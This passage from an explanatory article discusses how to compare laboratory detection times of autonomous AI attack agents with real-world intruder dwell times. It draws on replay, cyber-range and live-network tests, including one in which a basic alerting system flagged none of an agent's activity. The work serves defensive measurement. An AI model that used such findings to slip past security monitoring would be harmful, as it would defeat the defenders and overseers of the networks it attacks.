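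Every detector ranked the red-team days better than chance, but almost every alert was a false alarm, and the paper's own detector did worse than two simpler ones. One reason for these poor results was that a few red-team logins were hard to pick out from a day of ordinary activity. A detector that judges whole days also can't give a detection time in minutes, so it would have to be redesigned before anyone could compare it with the agent's 35 minutes.

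Recorded logs must also suit the monitoring. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) gave an AI investigator records of a multi-stage attack on a web server, along with records from the same server outside the attack period. The network-detection logs fitted the system's database, but the login and system logs didn't, so the researchers stored those as plain text. They also chose the time windows in advance, so the investigator didn't have to find the attack in months of logs.

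The main limitation of a replay is that a recorded intruder can't react. If the defender blocks an account after ten minutes, the recording continues as if the account still worked. A replay can therefore give a time to first alert for a human intruder, but any results after the defender's first action are unreliable.

### Adding background users

Simulated users can produce some of the harmless activity that a range usually lacks. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested automated defenders on a network of 37 virtual machines. Scripted users exchanged emails, opened files and logged in to other machines while an automated tool attacked the network for two hours. Adding the users raised the false-alert rate from 1.7% to 3.3% per time step for each type of attack activity.

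All the defenders that took action did worse on average with users present. The researchers scored them by the combined cost of the attack and of the defenders' actions, which could include shutting machines down or cutting them off from other parts of the network. Against an attacker that headed straight for its target, this cost rose by 80% to 109%, mainly because defenders acted on false alerts. Two of the three also let the attacker do more damage. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the attacker had more time while the defenders were busy with false alerts. A test range without user activity can't show this kind of delay.

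Five people experienced in log analysis also defended the network with users present. They had the lowest costs of any defenders that acted, largely because they were better at ignoring false alerts. But against the direct attacker, doing nothing had a slightly lower cost than the human defenders (2,883 against 2,956). A laboratory that borrows this design for a dwell-time comparison would therefore also have to record detection times.

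### Testing in live networks

A test on a live network, with real users and real alert queues, gives a realistic detection time only if the ordinary security team is on duty and doesn't know about the test. The ARTEMIS study by Lin and colleagues didn't meet this condition, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions they would otherwise have stopped. A researcher also watched every agent at all times and could end its session.

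These precautions were sensible on a network that people depended on, but because of them the study can't show how soon an unsuspecting team would have noticed the agents. If the IT staff had recorded when they first flagged each attacker, the researchers could still have compared agents and professionals under the same monitoring.

A copy of a live system is a safer alternative. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test on a separate version of the institute's research platform, which had the same detection systems as the real one but no real data. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other credentials. AISI gives no detection times, but the same attack could have one only with the more advanced system.

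Human red teams have already done tests with the ordinary team on duty. In 2023, CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, attacked a large federal organisation without notice, partly to measure how long an intruder could stay. The exercise took about eight months, and the red team worked openly with the defenders for the last three. Nobody had detected it before then, so the dwell time was more than roughly five months. The test wasn't entirely secret, because the red team told a few trusted contacts about the unpatched server it had used to get in. A thorough investigation at that point could have ended the dwell time early.

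CISA's next published pair of tests shows how much detection depends on the defender. *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (WaterISAC, 2026) reports that the agency attacked a water utility and a government-services organisation at the same time with nearly identical methods. According to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026), one organisation's SOC isolated machines within minutes, while the other organisation didn't know about the breach until CISA told it afterwards.

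eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* explains that the organisation that missed the breach did receive alerts but largely let the attack continue. A laboratory that timed detection to the first alert would have recorded a detection, whereas an IR firm would have recorded an external notification. In the successful defence, according to the GRC Report account, the utility's SOC quarantined the red team's first access, so CISA restarted the test from inside the network. Any detection time after the restart is therefore measured from a different starting point.

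A similar test with an AI agent would produce a detection time much closer to a dwell time than any range can. The researchers could keep the close supervision that Lin and colleagues used, as long as the supervisors didn't tell the SOC what they saw.

### Whether to use dwell time at all

Dwell time is useful as a rough reference because it comes from hundreds of real intrusions and already includes the queues, absent staff, dismissed alerts and missing sensors that laboratories leave out. Someone deciding whether to pay for a night shift needs to know that discovery often takes days, which they couldn't tell from a laboratory result of 35 minutes. Dwell time can also help identify bad assumptions. If the estimated delays had brought the worked case to 60 days, Sophos's 2-day median would have been a good reason to recheck the estimates.

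The best argument against ever making the comparison is that a published dwell time contains no information about the agent. If a laboratory replaced its agent with one that took twice as long to set off an alert, the industry median would stay the same. A ratio between the two figures also combines differences in attackers, defenders and how time is measured, and CISA's pair of tests shows that changing the defender alone can change the result from detection within minutes to no detection at all. Caveats don't solve this, because people tend to drop them when they repeat the number, as happened with Unit 42's 25-minute simulation.

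This argument is convincing when the question is how detectable an agent is, because testing human attackers on the same range provides a direct comparison that an industry median cannot. It is less convincing when the question is how long a real organisation might take to respond, because the alternative is to plan from a laboratory time that leaves out most of the delay. Dwell time is then a useful check on an estimate, but nobody should calculate a ratio between it and the laboratory time.

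### Sentences that hold and sentences that don't

The acceptable sentences in the table use the worked case, the invented human baseline and AISI's results on Zero Energy.

| Unacceptable | What is wrong | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| "AI intruders get caught 576 times faster than human ones." | It divides 14 days by 35 minutes, although the two clocks cover different events and different defenders. | "On the same range with the same monitoring, the median first alert came after 35 minutes for the agent and 50 minutes for human operators." |
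| "Defenders spot AI agents within 35 minutes." | It leaves out the undetected runs and treats a median as a maximum. | "On a simulated company network, AI defenders noticed the agent in seven of ten runs, after a median of 35 minutes. They missed it in the other three, which lasted about five and a half hours each." |
| "In a real company, the agent would have a dwell time of 2.6 days." | It turns one set of assumptions into a forecast. | "After a first alert at 35 minutes, staff might take anywhere from a few minutes to two and a half days to recognise the intrusion, depending on their working hours and how many true alerts they dismiss. Sophos's median dwell time for monitored customers was 2 days." |
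| "The agent needs 15.4 hours, but companies take 14 days to notice." | It compares the length of an attack with the time to discovery, and assumes that the 14 days would apply to this attack. | "The agent's median run reached its goal in 15.4 hours. The range had no security team, so the test doesn't show when one would have noticed." |

A headline can be accurate without including most of these details. "AI agent trips alarm sooner than human hackers in lab test" would fairly summarize the comparison with the human baseline. A correct article would not make "AI hackers caught in 35 minutes" a fair headline.
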